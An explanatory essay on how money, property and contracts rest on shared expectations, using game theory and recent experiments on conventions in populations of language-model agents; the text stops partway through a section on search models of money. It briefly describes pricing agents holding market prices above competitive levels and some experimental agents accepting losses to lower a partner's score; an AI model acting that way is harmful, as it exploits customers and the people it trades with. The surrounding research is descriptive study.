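# Whether AI agents will sustain or erode the conventions behind money, property and contracts

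## What does it mean that money, property and contracts rest on shared expectations?

Money, property and contracts are institutions, lasting systems of rules that organise how people deal with one another. They work largely because people expect one another to accept payment, respect ownership and keep promises. AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps and can trade, pay or sign contracts, have started to take part in these dealings. Because these institutions depend on shared expectations, they may grow stronger or weaker when the participants change. Most of the tools for working out which will happen come from game theory and the philosophy of institutions.

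A twenty-dollar banknote is a slip of printed paper, and a person who thought that no shop, landlord or bank would take it tomorrow would have no reason to take it today. A fence around a field keeps out sheep even if nobody respects it, but it does not keep out a neighbour who can climb. A farmer who expected every neighbour to climb it would have to guard the field in person or give up planting. A signed order for a hundred chairs has no use without shared expectations, because the joiner will not cut the wood without expecting payment and the buyer will not pay a deposit without expecting chairs.

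The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume traced money, property and contracts to convention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), he held that property arises from a general practice of leaving one another in possession of what each has acquired, that gold and silver gradually become means of payment in a similar way, and that a promise binds because a certain form of words exposes the speaker to a penalty for breaking it. These conventions don't require a prior agreement. Hume's example was two men in a rowing boat who fall into a common stroke without discussing it, each pulling because the other does.

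### A game with two equilibria

Game theorists study choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In the standard example, two friends, A and B, want to have dinner together but cannot talk beforehand. They like two restaurants, Luigi's and Fabio's, equally. Each friend gets a payoff of 1 if they meet and 0 if they do not. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B goes to Luigi's | B goes to Fabio's |
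|---|---|---|
| **A goes to Luigi's** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A goes to Fabio's** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by changing their own action alone. Leaving aside choices by coin toss, this game has two equilibria: both friends go to Luigi's, or both go to Fabio's. If both are heading for Luigi's and A switches to Fabio's, A's payoff falls from 1 to 0. A coordination game is a situation like this one, with several equilibria in which each party does best by matching the other.

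Where A should go depends on where A expects B to go, not on the food. If A thinks that B will choose Luigi's with probability p, then Luigi's is worth p to A and Fabio's is worth 1 − p, so A should go to Luigi's whenever p is above one half. If silver and shells replace the restaurants, the same table describes two traders deciding what to accept as payment. In a large population, the calculation gives a tipping point, which is the share of people who must change their behaviour to make it worthwhile for the rest to change too.

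One equilibrium can also be better for everyone than another. In the stag hunt, a game that goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau, two hunters get 2 each if they hunt a stag together. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0, and one who hunts hare gets 1 whatever the other does. It is an equilibrium for both to hunt stag, but also for both to hunt hare, which gives them 1 each instead of 2. Trade on credit is more like this game than like the dinner. A merchant who loses confidence in the others can choose a safer option, such as demanding payment in advance. If everyone does this, everyone is poorer, though nobody made a mistake given what they expected.

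People who cannot talk can still reach the same equilibrium by choosing a focal point, an option that stands out to each of them and that each can suppose will stand out to the others. Thomas Schelling, an American economist, gave an example in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked students when and where they would try to meet a stranger in New York without being able to arrange it, and the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. The station was no better a place to meet than any bar, but it stood out, and each student could suppose that the stranger would notice this too.

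In another of Schelling's informal tests, three people had to write the letters A, B and C in the same order without conferring. ABC was chosen by 9 of 12 people in one role, 10 of 12 in another and 14 of 16 in the third. If one person were picked at random from each group, all three would have written ABC about 55% of the time, whereas three people choosing at random would match about 3% of the time. What stands out varies with the people, the place and the period, and an option often stands out because of precedent. The dollar is the obvious thing to offer in Ohio, for example, because people there have offered dollars before.

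### Lewis's definition

The American philosopher David Lewis built on Hume and Schelling in *Convention* (1969), and most later writers on the subject start from Lewis's definition. It concerns a population, a situation that keeps recurring among its members, and a regularity in how they behave in that situation. Let the population be Americans, the situation a sale, and the regularity that sellers take dollars. The regularity is a convention if the following hold, and if it is common knowledge that they hold:

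- Everyone conforms. Sellers do take dollars.
- Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
- Everyone ranks the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way. Traders would all sooner share one currency than split between two.
- Everyone wants universal conformity so long as no more than one person is holding out. A seller who takes dollars also wants the last holdout to take them. Equilibrium alone does not guarantee this, since it concerns only whether a person would gain by changing their own action.
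- Some other regularity, incompatible with this one, would have served. Had nearly everyone used silver coins, everyone would have wanted the rest to use silver coins too.

Common knowledge means that everyone knows a thing, knows that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Doubt at the higher levels can change what people do. Suppose a grocer takes dollars and knows that the wholesaler takes them, but suspects that the wholesaler thinks grocers are about to stop. The grocer then has to wonder whether the wholesaler will still want dollars next week, and may begin refusing them even though nobody has yet lost faith in the currency itself.

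Philosophers have disputed nearly every part of Lewis's account of convention. Lewis later relaxed the requirement of universal conformity to allow occasional exceptions. Tyler Burge pointed out that an isolated people who believe theirs is the only possible language still speak it by convention, so participants need not know of an alternative. Ken Binmore and Richard Moore reject the common-knowledge condition. Robert Sugden raises the most damaging objection for property, which is that someone in possession of a field wants others to give way, not to stand firm as the possessor does, and so does not prefer universal conformity.

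Under a looser definition, a convention is a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it, when another regularity would have worked too. This keeps Lewis's central idea and also covers property. His stricter conditions are still useful as a list of what a newcomer could disrupt. An AI agent might accept dollars as reliably as any grocer and still rank outcomes differently from the people around it, or leave them unable to tell what it expects of them.

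### Norms and laws

Drivers in the United States have a reason to keep right even without police enforcement, because they want to avoid a crash. Many conventions also become norms, rules that people follow partly because others disapprove of or punish breaches. Lewis thought this usually happens because anyone who breaks an established convention acts against their own interest and against what others want and expect of them, and the others respond with reproach or distrust. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that this shows only a tendency, since rational people could in principle keep up a convention without ever thinking of blaming anyone who broke it.

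Contracts depend on norms more than currencies do. A carpenter who has already been paid in full would gain by keeping the wood as well as the money. Fear that other customers will hear of it and go elsewhere deters the carpenter, so the most important shared expectation is about how third parties will treat someone who cheats.

Laws also have an identifiable source, such as a court. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, describe a legal order as one in which people base their conduct on that body's judgements of right and wrong. The rule people follow can differ from the written law. Hindriks and Guala (2014), in *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria*, use the example of American highways with a legal limit of 65 miles per hour, where much of the traffic moves at 65 to 75. Police seldom stop a car going 67, and drivers know this. The limit in practice is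 about 75, and neither the police nor the drivers have a reason to change what they do.

### Searle against Hindriks and Guala

Philosophers disagree about whether an institution is only a pattern of this kind. The American philosopher John Searle holds that it is more than that. He distinguishes rules that regulate things people could do anyway, such as driving, from constitutive rules, which create something new and have the form "X counts as Y in C". For example, certain printed bills (X) count as money (Y) in the United States (C), and squirrel pelts counted as money in medieval Finland. Paper functions as money only because people collectively accept that it has that status, whereas a knife cuts because of a physical property, its sharpness. The status of money also brings rights and obligations.

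The philosopher Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala, who works in economics, think that Searle's rules are ordinary rules with a name added. They define an institution as a set of rules in equilibrium that meets three conditions. It solves a coordination problem with several solutions, people coordinate by responding to a common signal, and they can represent the solution to themselves in symbols. The last condition excludes animals. A male speckled wood butterfly holding a patch of sunlight nearly always drives off an intruder, which looks like respect for the first occupant, but butterflies, unlike people, cannot switch to another rule.

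Hindriks and Guala imagine a simple form of land ownership to show that the naming adds nothing to the rule. Each of two people follows the strategy "use the land if I occupied it first, and leave it alone if the other did". They argue that this amounts to one rule: whoever occupies land first has the right to its exclusive use. The word "property" lets us split that rule into two: land that a person occupies first is that person's property, and people have the right to exclusive use of their property. The two rules together have Searle's form, but people who follow them behave exactly as they did before. The word saves effort, because someone who says "this field is my property" tells a stranger both how they came by the field and that the stranger must not use it.

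Searle objects that this account doesn't explain where the owner's right comes from. The two strategies are instructions about using land, but an owner doesn't have to use it. An owner has a claim against other people, and no set of instructions amounts to a claim. Searle makes the same argument about promises. Legal penalties aside, a driver's only reason for driving on the right is that everyone else does, but a person who has promised to repay a loan owes the money even if most other people are breaking their promises.

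The central question is whether an obligation gives someone a reason to act that does not depend on what they want. For the narrower question of whether an institution will last, the equilibrium account is more useful because observers can check the conditions it depends on, namely what each party gains by deviating and what each expects the others to do. Searle's objection matters when those conditions no longer hold. An agent that respects ownership only when it benefits from doing so behaves just like one that treats "this is hers" as a reason in itself, until theft becomes profitable and safe.

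### Do institutions rest on force?

A sceptic may object that the state upholds property and contracts by using force to change people's incentives, and that citizens' expectations of one another hardly matter. On this view, people respect the fence because the police will come if they don't, and the buyer honours the order for chairs because a court can seize their assets.

Kaushik Basu, a former chief economist of the World Bank, illustrates the sceptic's case with a numerical example before arguing against it. Two citizens can each comply with a rule or breach it. If both comply they get 7 each, and if both breach they get 2 each. If only one breaches, that one gets 8 and the other gets 1. Each does better by breaching, whatever the other does, so both breach. Suppose the law then imposes a fine of 2 for each breach. If the other citizen complies, breaching now yields 6 and complying yields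 7. If the other breaches, breaching yields 0 and complying yields 1. Complying is now better in both cases, so the law appears to have changed the game.

But Basu observes in *Why some laws are obeyed, and some are almost ignored* that a law is only ink on paper, and somebody has to collect the fine. Basu's lecture slides therefore add the enforcer as a third player. The table below lists the enforcer's payoff last and, in the middle row, the complier's payoff first.

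| | Enforcer ignores breaches | Enforcer punishes breaches |
|---|---|---|
| **Both citizens comply** | 7, 7, 0 | 7, 7, 1 |
| **One complies, one breaches** | 1, 8, 2 | 1, 6, 1 |
| **Both breach** | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 1 |

There are again two equilibria. In one, both citizens breach and the enforcer looks away, since punishing would lower the enforcer's payoff from 2 to 1. In the other, both comply and the enforcer is ready to punish, since looking away would lower the enforcer's payoff from 1 to 0. Passing the law makes one of these existing equilibria the focal point without changing any of the payoffs. Basu draws the broad conclusion that a republic's might lies in "nothing more than the beliefs and expectations of ordinary people" (quoted in Kelley, 2018, *Law and society rely upon a 'Republic of Belief'*).

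The result depends on the enforcer's payoffs, and Odorović (2020), reviewing Basu's book *The Republic of Beliefs*, questions where they come from. Enforcement takes effort, so an officer needs a reason to do it. If the reason is that a superior would punish inaction, that penalty belongs in the payoff table. But it is hard to see why a superior would punish an officer for letting a fast driver pass if there were no speed limit. In that case, the law does change payoffs, because it changes the officer's.

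The economists Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite, in *Laws and Authority* (2016), give an answer that also covers the superior. If tax officers, judges and jailers all acted as though a law taxed everyone at 12.27% of income, and disciplined colleagues who did not, each of them would do best to carry on, whether or not the law existed. Real officials have also followed rules that were not the law. The US constitution forbids the government to take property without due process, yet during the Second World War American officials imprisoned Japanese Americans and took their property, and the courts, up to the Supreme Court, went along. Conversely, shops in Connecticut openly sold contraceptives despite a statute against it. These cases support the claim that officials' use of force depends on expectations, but they do not show that a population would ever settle on 12.27% without a statute to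 point to, so Odorović's doubt is still partly justified.

Hadfield and Weingast model a legal order without a state. One seller deals repeatedly with two buyers and can profit by short-changing them. A buyer can respond only by refusing to trade for one period. One buyer's refusal doesn't deter the seller, but two together do. However, a buyer who joins a boycott loses a period of trade, and each buyer has a private opinion about what counts as a breach, so neither can predict when the other will act. They need a public source of verdicts, and both must know that both consult it. Each buyer will take part only if the verdicts match that buyer's own opinion often enough to make up for the trade lost in boycotts over the other buyer's grievances. The verdicts must also be clear, stable and impartial enough to predict. Hadfield and Weingast point to ancient Athens, which had a substantial legal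 order but no specialised enforcement agency, and to medieval Iceland and gold-rush California. They accept that a state transforms legal order, but deny that law requires one.

Organised force itself rests on shared expectations, so it is not an alternative to them. Force still matters, because a lone shoplifter has to reckon with the police however much the police depend on one another. This is why institutions survive a steady trickle of offenders. Laws can also work through conscience. Mailath and colleagues accept that some people would feel guilty about breaking a law, and leave this out only to keep their model simple.

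Physical strength also limits what expectations can do. In the all-inclusive game that Mailath and colleagues describe, in which every possible human action is a move, a person with enough strength, weapons or allies does not get locked up, whatever everyone else expects. Expectations only determine which of the arrangements allowed by the balance of power takes hold. Similarly, in Hadfield and Weingast's model, the rules must serve everyone whose help is essential to enforcement, but don't have to serve anyone else. This becomes important if highly capable AI systems ever have to decide whether to respect human property.

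### AI agents and three possible outcomes

Most current AI agents run on a large language model (LLM), a model trained on text. An agent acts on behalf of a principal, the person or organisation that sets its task and usually bears the consequences of its mistakes. The trade press reported several commercial uses in autumn 2026. Agents already search, text and shop for people, and startups have raised $515 million to build online services for them, according to PYMNTS's *Startups Raise $515 Million to Build AI Agents Their Own Internet* (2026). The card network Mastercard has partnered with OpenAI and Tencent to widen access to purchases by agents, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Forms OpenAI and Tencent Partnerships to Drive Agentic Commerce* (2026). Agents also increasingly buy digital services with cryptocurrency, which PYMNTS's *AI Micropayments Point to Crypto’s Role in Agentic Commerce*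 (2026) treats as the beginning of a practical market for automated payments. In the survey behind PYMNTS's *Shoppers Would Send AI Agents to Marketplaces Over Brand Sites* (2026), 40% of consumers would send an agent to a marketplace even if prices and shipping were identical elsewhere. These figures measure investment and intentions, not how much money agents actually spend.

Agents that join a convention can sustain, exploit or unravel it. They sustain it if they follow it and other participants can still rightly expect it to be followed. For example, an agent pays a carpenter on time, and the carpenter takes the next order from an agent as readily as from a person. Agents exploit a convention if they profit at others' expense while it survives. Pricing agents do this when they keep prices across a market above the competitive level: customers overpay, but everyone still accepts the currency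 and the goods still arrive. Agents unravel a convention if their conduct gives other participants reason to stop conforming, as when so many agents withdraw their deposits from a bank at once that the remaining depositors would be foolish to leave their money there.

When agents exploit a convention, it can unravel. Hadfield and Weingast's buyers uphold the rules only while they benefit enough to justify the effort, and people who lose enough to agents may decide that a convention is no longer worth upholding. Unravelling is not always a loss, however. The equilibria in Basu's book, as Odorović summarises it, include widespread bribery and a labour market in which employers discriminate because other employers do. Agents that faithfully reproduced these practices would be sustaining conventions that most people would be better off without.

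## How does a convention change when AI agents join the population?

A convention gives way when enough people stop following it. A small extension of the restaurant game shows how many that is.

### The tipping point

Suppose two traders who both use convention A get a payoff of *a* each, two who both use convention B get *b* each, and two who fail to match get nothing. Let *q* be the share of the population that uses B. A trader who meets others at random can expect (1 − *q*)*a* from using A and *qb* from using B. B is the better choice when *qb* is greater than (1 − *q*)*a*, which rearranges to

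*q* > *a*/(*a* + *b*).

Let A be payment in dollars, with *a* = 3, and B payment in a clumsier digital token, with *b* = 2. The tipping point is 3/(3 + 2), or 60%. When half the population uses the token, a trader gets 1.5 on average from dollars and 1 from the token, so the trader stays with dollars. When 70% use it, the trader gets 0.9 from dollars and 1.4 from the token, and switches.

Now suppose a block of AI agents joins the population, and their owners have set them to use only the token. Everyone else starts with dollars and switches whenever switching pays. If the block makes up 50% of the population, nobody switches, even though half of every dollar user's attempted trades now fail. If it makes up 61%, everyone else switches, and the whole population then gets 2 per trade instead of 3. Going back would take a block of just over 40% committed to dollars, because dollar trades pay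 more and so switching to dollars is worthwhile even when fewer people use them. If both conventions pay the same, the tipping point is 50% in either direction.

### Why smaller committed groups can win

In experiments, committed groups often change a convention with far less than half of the population. The formula overestimates the share they need because it assumes that every trader knows *q*. Real traders estimate it from a few recent meetings, so they can get it wrong.

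In a simple model, two conventions, A and B, work equally well. A quarter of the population always uses B. The other traders start with A and then use whichever convention they met in most of their last five meetings. By chance, about 10% of them will have met B at least three times in five. They switch, raising B's share of the population to 33%. At that level, 20% of the others have met mostly B, so the share rises to 40%, then 49%, then 61%, and soon everyone uses B. If only 10% of the population is committed to B, it stops spreading because chance converts only about 1% of the others.

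In this calculation, the block needed to change the convention is about 17%, compared with 50% when traders know the true share. With the dollar and the token, a trader must have met the token four times in five before it looks better, and the block needed falls from 60% to about 40%. Both figures rise again if traders have longer memories, because a long record is less likely to mislead them.

Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, simulated simple agents that copy the majority around them, while a committed minority that never gives up its convention moves among them. In many set-ups, the minority won whenever the simulation ran long enough. Movement sped up the change most, and memory slowed it.

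A convention can fall even without a committed group, if enough people happen to make mistakes at once. The economist H. Peyton Young modelled this in *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993). People in his model look at a sample of recent play and choose the best reply to it, but occasionally choose at random. Any convention will eventually fall to a run of mistakes, but some need a longer run than others. If a trader looks at ten recent trades, six mistaken uses of the token would make it look as good as dollars, whereas four mistaken uses of dollars would be enough to dislodge the token. If each trade has a 5% chance of being a mistake, six mistakes in ten are several hundred times rarer than four, so over a very long period the population spends nearly all its time on dollars. Young proved that this share approaches 100% as mistakes become rarer, and called such a convention stochastically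 stable.

The convention that lasts is the one hardest to dislodge, which may not be the best one. In the stag hunt, two hunters who cooperate get 2 each from a stag, and one who tries alone gets nothing. If a hare were worth 1.5, a hunter would have to be at least 75% sure that the other would join before going after the stag. A few mistakes would push confidence below that level, so the population would spend most of its time hunting hares, earning 1.5 each instead of 2.

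### What AI agents alter

For people, Young's long run could mean centuries. AI agents shorten it because they can revise their choices more often. A household may reconsider how it pays once in several years, while a purchasing agent can do so at every transaction, so an unlikely run of mistakes that takes a million decisions to occur will happen much sooner. But fast revision also helps preserve an established convention, since newcomers that adapt quickly soon do what everyone around them does.

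Owners can copy an agent at little cost, so a committed group no longer has to recruit its members one by one. If 100 agents joined a town of 300 people, they would make up a quarter of the population. How often each agent trades matters too. If 1,000 people make one trade a day each and ten agents make 100 each, the agents account for half of the trading that anyone encounters, though they are only 1% of the traders. A software company can create a committed group without planning to, by shipping its agents with one payment method switched on and no easy way to change it.

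The biggest departure from Young's model, which assumes independent mistakes, is that copies of one AI system can err together. If ten traders each have a 5% chance of a mistake and err independently, the chance that six or more err at once is about three in a million. If the ten are copies that respond identically, it is 5%. This correlated behaviour makes errors add up instead of cancelling out. An update to a model can also change the behaviour of thousands of agents at once.

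### Conventions among language-model agents

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether LLM agents form conventions. They used the naming game, in which players try to pick the same name as their partner. A program drew two agents at random from a population of 24 and showed each the same ten letters in a freshly shuffled order. Each agent gained 100 points if they picked the same letter and lost 50 if they did not. The instructions included a record of the agent's last five meetings, but they described a game with one partner and did not mention a wider population, so no agent had a reason to aim for a group-wide convention.

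The researchers used Meta's Llama 2, 3 and 3.1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with only one model in each population. Every model's populations settled on a single letter, and they did so within 15 rounds for every model except Llama 2, the least advanced. Each round had as many meetings as there were agents. Llama 3 populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did populations choosing from all 26 letters.

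Flint Ashery and colleagues noticed that some of the agents accepted a loss to lower the other player's score. Lewis's definition of a convention requires the parties to rank outcomes in roughly the same way, and an agent that treats its partner as an opponent does not meet that requirement.

When Q and M were the only options, agents with no past meetings chose each about half the time. Yet all 40 Llama 3 populations and all 40 Llama 3.1 populations settled on M, as did 36 of 40 for Llama 2 and 26 of 40 for Claude. The researchers call this collective bias, a preference that appears in the group although they could not find it in agents tested alone. Chance could explain Claude's result, which is close to an even split, but not the Llama results.

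The bias comes from how agents react to a mixed record. A Llama 3.1 agent nearly always repeated a letter that had just matched and nearly always switched after a mismatch. After two mismatches, however, its choice depended on the letter. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 85% of the time, but with the letters swapped, an agent chose Q only 45% of the time. This bias accumulates because every agent that plays M adds an M to its partner's record. The researchers found the same kind of bias when they replaced the letters with random six-character strings.

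They then filled every agent's memory with one letter and made some agents, the committed group, play the other letter at every meeting. The table gives the size of the smallest committed group that got the remaining agents to switch.

| Model | Population | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
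| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Both letters carried the same reward, so the formula gives a tipping point of 50% in every cell. The actual figures run from zero to two thirds, and the gap between the columns reflects each model's collective bias. The figures are rough because the researchers ran each test only ten times, or three times for Llama 3. The zero comes from Llama 3.1 populations, which began in complete agreement on Q but abandoned it for M with no committed agents present and no change in the rewards.

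In a comparable 2018 experiment with people, Damon Centola and colleagues found that committed minorities overturned an established name once they made up roughly a quarter of the group. Claude's 21% is close to this, while the Llama figures fall on both sides of it. The human threshold also varies. Flint Ashery and colleagues cite estimates of 30–40% for gender conventions in corporate leadership, and of as little as 0.3% for some linguistic and social changes. The AI results still differ in kind, because the threshold could change more than sixfold within one model when the researchers swapped two meaningless letters.

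### Do the models only repeat what they have read?

LLMs are trained on text that includes papers about the naming game, so Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg argued in *Emergent LLM Behaviors Are Observationally Equivalent to Data Leakage* (2025) that the agents might be reproducing a published result. They showed a model the instructions and asked whether it recognised the set-up. It identified a coordination game, recommended repeating a choice after a match, and predicted rapid agreement on one action. They also thought the consensus trivial, since an agent that repeats whatever word last matched will keep using it.

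In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered that the model had described a different game. It expected to face one partner throughout, as did every model that the three researchers questioned. Sticking with the first match makes sense in a two-player game, but in a population different pairs match on different words, and the group would never agree if every pair kept its own. The results with committed minorities are further evidence against a memorised script, because the textbook advice to an agent in a settled population is to keep using the established word. Llama 3.1's abandonment of Q is also evidence, because no published outcome of the game would predict it and the other models did not repeat it.

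The reply rebuts the idea that agents recite a known outcome. But they could still have learned their rule of thumb, repeating a choice after a match and switching after a mismatch, from descriptions of such games. For agents in commerce, where the rule came from matters mainly when the situation is unlike anything in the training text.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, August 2026) at first gave the sceptics some support. It ran 24-agent naming games with twelve open-weight models, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Ten of the models formed conventions in most runs, and six reached agreement at the earliest point the test could register. For the five of these six with surviving full records, partners matched in each of the first twenty meetings, always on the first name in the list. Partners choosing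 at random from the ten names would match one time in ten, so the agents seemed to be recalling a name without negotiating at all.

However, every agent had seen the names in the same order, and the program counted an unreadable reply as a vote for the first name. Bin Tareaf then gave each agent its own shuffled list and replaced unreadable replies with a random name. The five models still agreed, but needed 75 to 129 meetings instead of 50. A sixth model, Qwen2.5-7B, agreed in only two runs out of three and took at least 14 times as long as before. Agents that agreed still tended to choose the same name as before the shuffle, so they shared a preference for the name itself as well as its place in the list. Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists from the start, so list order cannot explain their result. Their agents also shared a preference for a particular name, always settling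 on A when it was available.

In Schelling's terms, A is a focal point. Copies of one model converge on the same focal point far more reliably than Schelling's students did, which makes a first convention easy to establish. The model's developer also has a large influence on what that convention will be, knowingly or not.

The benchmark supports the reply on committed minorities. In one run with the model Qwen3-32B, six committed agents out of 24 overturned a convention that the whole population had held, within 162 meetings. Each mismatch with a committed agent gave another agent a reason to switch. Bin Tareaf chose this run as an illustration, so it shows that such a reversal can happen but not how often. Seven of the models tested had a measurable tipping point. Two switched conventions at a committed share of 20%, and the other five needed 30% or more. None had a tipping point within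 the 21–25% range that Bin Tareaf takes from the human experiment. In two other models, no minority up to 40% succeeded.

Small changes to the agents' instructions also had large effects. When Bin Tareaf wrote the agents' personal descriptions as a table instead of a sentence, populations of the model Phi-3 went from forming conventions in 90% of runs to forming none. With a self-interested persona, populations of a small version of Llama 3.1 went from never forming a convention to always forming one. A test of one model under one set of instructions is therefore weak evidence about AI agents in general.

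### Group size, networks and indirect routes

Some of the same researchers have since asked whether results from two dozen agents hold for thousands. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each of four models was to choose each of two words for each possible memory. They then simulated large populations of agents that chose with those probabilities. Interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that individual agents already had, sometimes created one, and sometimes reversed it. When choosing between "her" and "his", individual agents had nearly the same preference whichever model they ran on, but populations of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while populations of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his".

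Larger groups were also more predictable. For one pair of words, the share of GPT-4o populations that settled on the favoured word rose from 63% to 100% as the groups grew. Above a certain size, which was two agents in one case and about 10,000 in another, the same word won every time. A company that tested fifty agents could therefore see either word win, then deploy a million agents that always settle on the same one. However, large Llama populations never settled on either "old" or "young".

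These simulations let any agent meet any other. Most real traders deal mainly with a few partners, while some, such as marketplaces and payment firms, deal with almost everyone. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated between 1,000 and 100,000 agents on networks of different shapes. On the most uneven network, with 10,000 agents, the median share of the population that had to be committed to overturn a convention was 3% when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they held the least connected positions.

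Randomly placed groups could usually overturn a convention more easily in a network than in a fully mixed population. For agents running on the model Phi-4, the median share needed to overturn the stronger convention fell from 29% in a mixed population to 13% in a sparse network where each agent had four neighbours. For Llama agents, it rose from 24% to 31%. Tests in mixed populations may therefore overstate how robust a convention is, but the error depends on the model.

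Networks can also prevent a single convention from forming. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) connected 16 agents based on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in networks where each had three neighbours. In networks with tight clusters, about nine in ten meetings ended in a match, yet several conventions often coexisted. Agents that linked clusters did worst because their neighbours followed different conventions. When agents had longer memories, more of the old disagreements persisted. An agent that trades smoothly with its regular partners may therefore be following a local convention that fails elsewhere.

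Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also compared the agents' choices with two simple rules, one that picks whatever has earned most in the past and one that picks the best reply to what partners have recently played. The second rule fitted better, which supports using the tipping-point formula for LLM agents, with the remembered share in place of the true share.

A convention that resists a direct challenge may still be replaced in stages. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured what share of a large population must be committed to a new convention to move the rest to it, for every pair of conventions in a set of eight. With one DeepSeek model, a committed group of 3% could move the population from one particular word to another, but the reverse took 63%. No committed group of any size could bring about one of the changes directly, but a group could do so by first establishing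 a third word and then moving the population from that word to its target. Fewer than one in ten routes through a single intermediate word took less total effort than the direct challenge.

The mere presence of the third option on the list can lower the share needed to reach the target, even if nobody promotes it. A group that stops too early can also leave the population stuck on a word that nobody was promoting, which happened in 3–13% of the cases that Flint and colleagues examined. Because these thresholds depend on the model, they may shift whenever agents' owners adopt a new release, so a secure convention could become easy to overturn even though nobody has challenged it.

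### From names to money and property

The naming game is most relevant to choices that neither law nor habit has settled, such as which token two software agents accept from each other or which invoice format they use. In these cases, as in the game, making the same choice as the other agent matters most. Agents can evidently find a common standard without an authority, but a model's quirks or a small, well-placed group can then overturn it.

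An established currency such as the dollar is harder to displace. People owe taxes and debts in dollars, and shops quote prices in them, which raises the payoff from matching on dollars. Under the formula, if matching on dollars is worth 9 and matching on the token is worth 1, the tipping point is 90%. Flint and colleagues studied only conventions with equal payoffs, so no such advantage kept a population on its existing convention.

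People also save currencies, unlike names. An agent in the naming game that switches from Q to M loses at most a few points while the others switch, but someone who holds dollars when others abandon them loses wealth. Holders therefore have a reason to defend the currency, but also a reason to sell it early if they think others are about to. The naming game gives agents no similar reason to switch before the others.

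Commercial agents are less free to switch than those in the experiments. If a principal tells an agent to pay in dollars, it will do so however many tokens it encounters. Principals can also make matters worse by giving thousands of agents the same instruction. None of these experiments mixed people with AI agents, and nearly all used copies of a single model. No one yet knows how quickly people would follow agents to a new convention, or agents would follow people.

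Naming games are a limited guide to property and contracts, mainly because nobody in them can gain by cheating. An agent that picks the wrong name loses points along with its partner, whereas a thief gains what the owner loses and does best when everyone else keeps respecting property. The game can therefore show agents sustaining or eroding a convention, but not exploiting one.

Bin Tareaf's benchmark suggests that success at matching does not carry over to situations where players are tempted to cheat. The same twelve models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better in any single round by cheating, like Basu's two citizens before the fine. People typically cooperate between 20% and 50% of the time in this game. None of the models fell in that range, and most cooperated far more often. Their cooperation was also fragile. Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate fell by 58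 percentage points when Bin Tareaf swapped the order in which the instructions listed the two actions, without changing the payoffs.

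## Would AI agents go on using money?

Barter is slow mainly because two traders seldom want each other's goods at the same time. A dentist who wants bread has to find a baker who needs dental work. If one trader in ten sells what the dentist wants, and one in ten wants dental work, only one meeting in a hundred suits both sides. Economists call this the double coincidence of wants problem. With money, the dentist can treat anyone who needs treatment and spend the fee at any bakery.

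A dentist who accepts money gives up something useful for something that helps only if others, such as a baker, will accept it too. *A Search-Theoretic Approach to Monetary Economics* (Kiyotaki and Wright, 1993) models this decision, and the model can be used to work out how many people have to accept money for it to survive.

### When it pays to accept money

In the model, a large population of traders meet in pairs at random. Each makes one kind of good, at no cost, and wants only some of the goods that others make. Some traders start with a coin instead of a good. The coin is fiat money, meaning it has no use of its own. A trader can hold only one coin at a time and cannot make anything until they spend it, so taking a coin means giving up the chance to barter in the meantime.

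Let *x* be the chance that a random trader wants your good, and suppose you are equally likely to want theirs. Let *m* be the chance that a random trader accepts money. When you meet someone who has a good to offer, your prospects depend on what you are holding:

- With your own good, you get what you want if you want their good and they want yours. The chance of this is *x* × *x*.
- With a coin, you get what you want if you want their good and they accept money. The chance of this is *x* × *m*.

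The coin is better when *xm* is greater than *x*², that is, when *m* is greater than *x*. You therefore gain from accepting money only if other traders are more likely to accept it than to want your good. In *The Search-Theoretic Approach to Monetary Economics*, Rupert, Schindler and colleagues derive the same condition from the full model, which also counts the value of later meetings.

Suppose that *x* is one in ten. A trader with a good can then barter in 1% of these meetings. If half of all traders accept money, a trader with a coin can buy in 5% of them, so a seller should take the coin. If only 5% accept money, the coin works in 0.5% of meetings, and a seller should refuse it. There are three equilibria:

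- Everyone accepts money, because a coin then works in 10% of meetings.
- Nobody accepts money, because a coin never works.
- Traders accept money exactly 10% of the time. A coin and a good then each work in 1% of meetings, so nobody gains by changing.

The 10% equilibrium is a tipping point. If slightly more than 10% of traders accept money, everyone should accept it, and if slightly fewer do, nobody should. If 1,000 traders all accept money, more than 900 would have to start refusing it before the rest had a reason to refuse it too.

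Money can survive so many refusals because barter is a poor alternative. If half of the traders hold coins and everyone accepts them, traders get what they want 2.75 times as often as they would without coins. The choice resembles the stag hunt game, with money as the option that offers a larger reward but depends on others accepting it, and barter as the safer option that offers much less.

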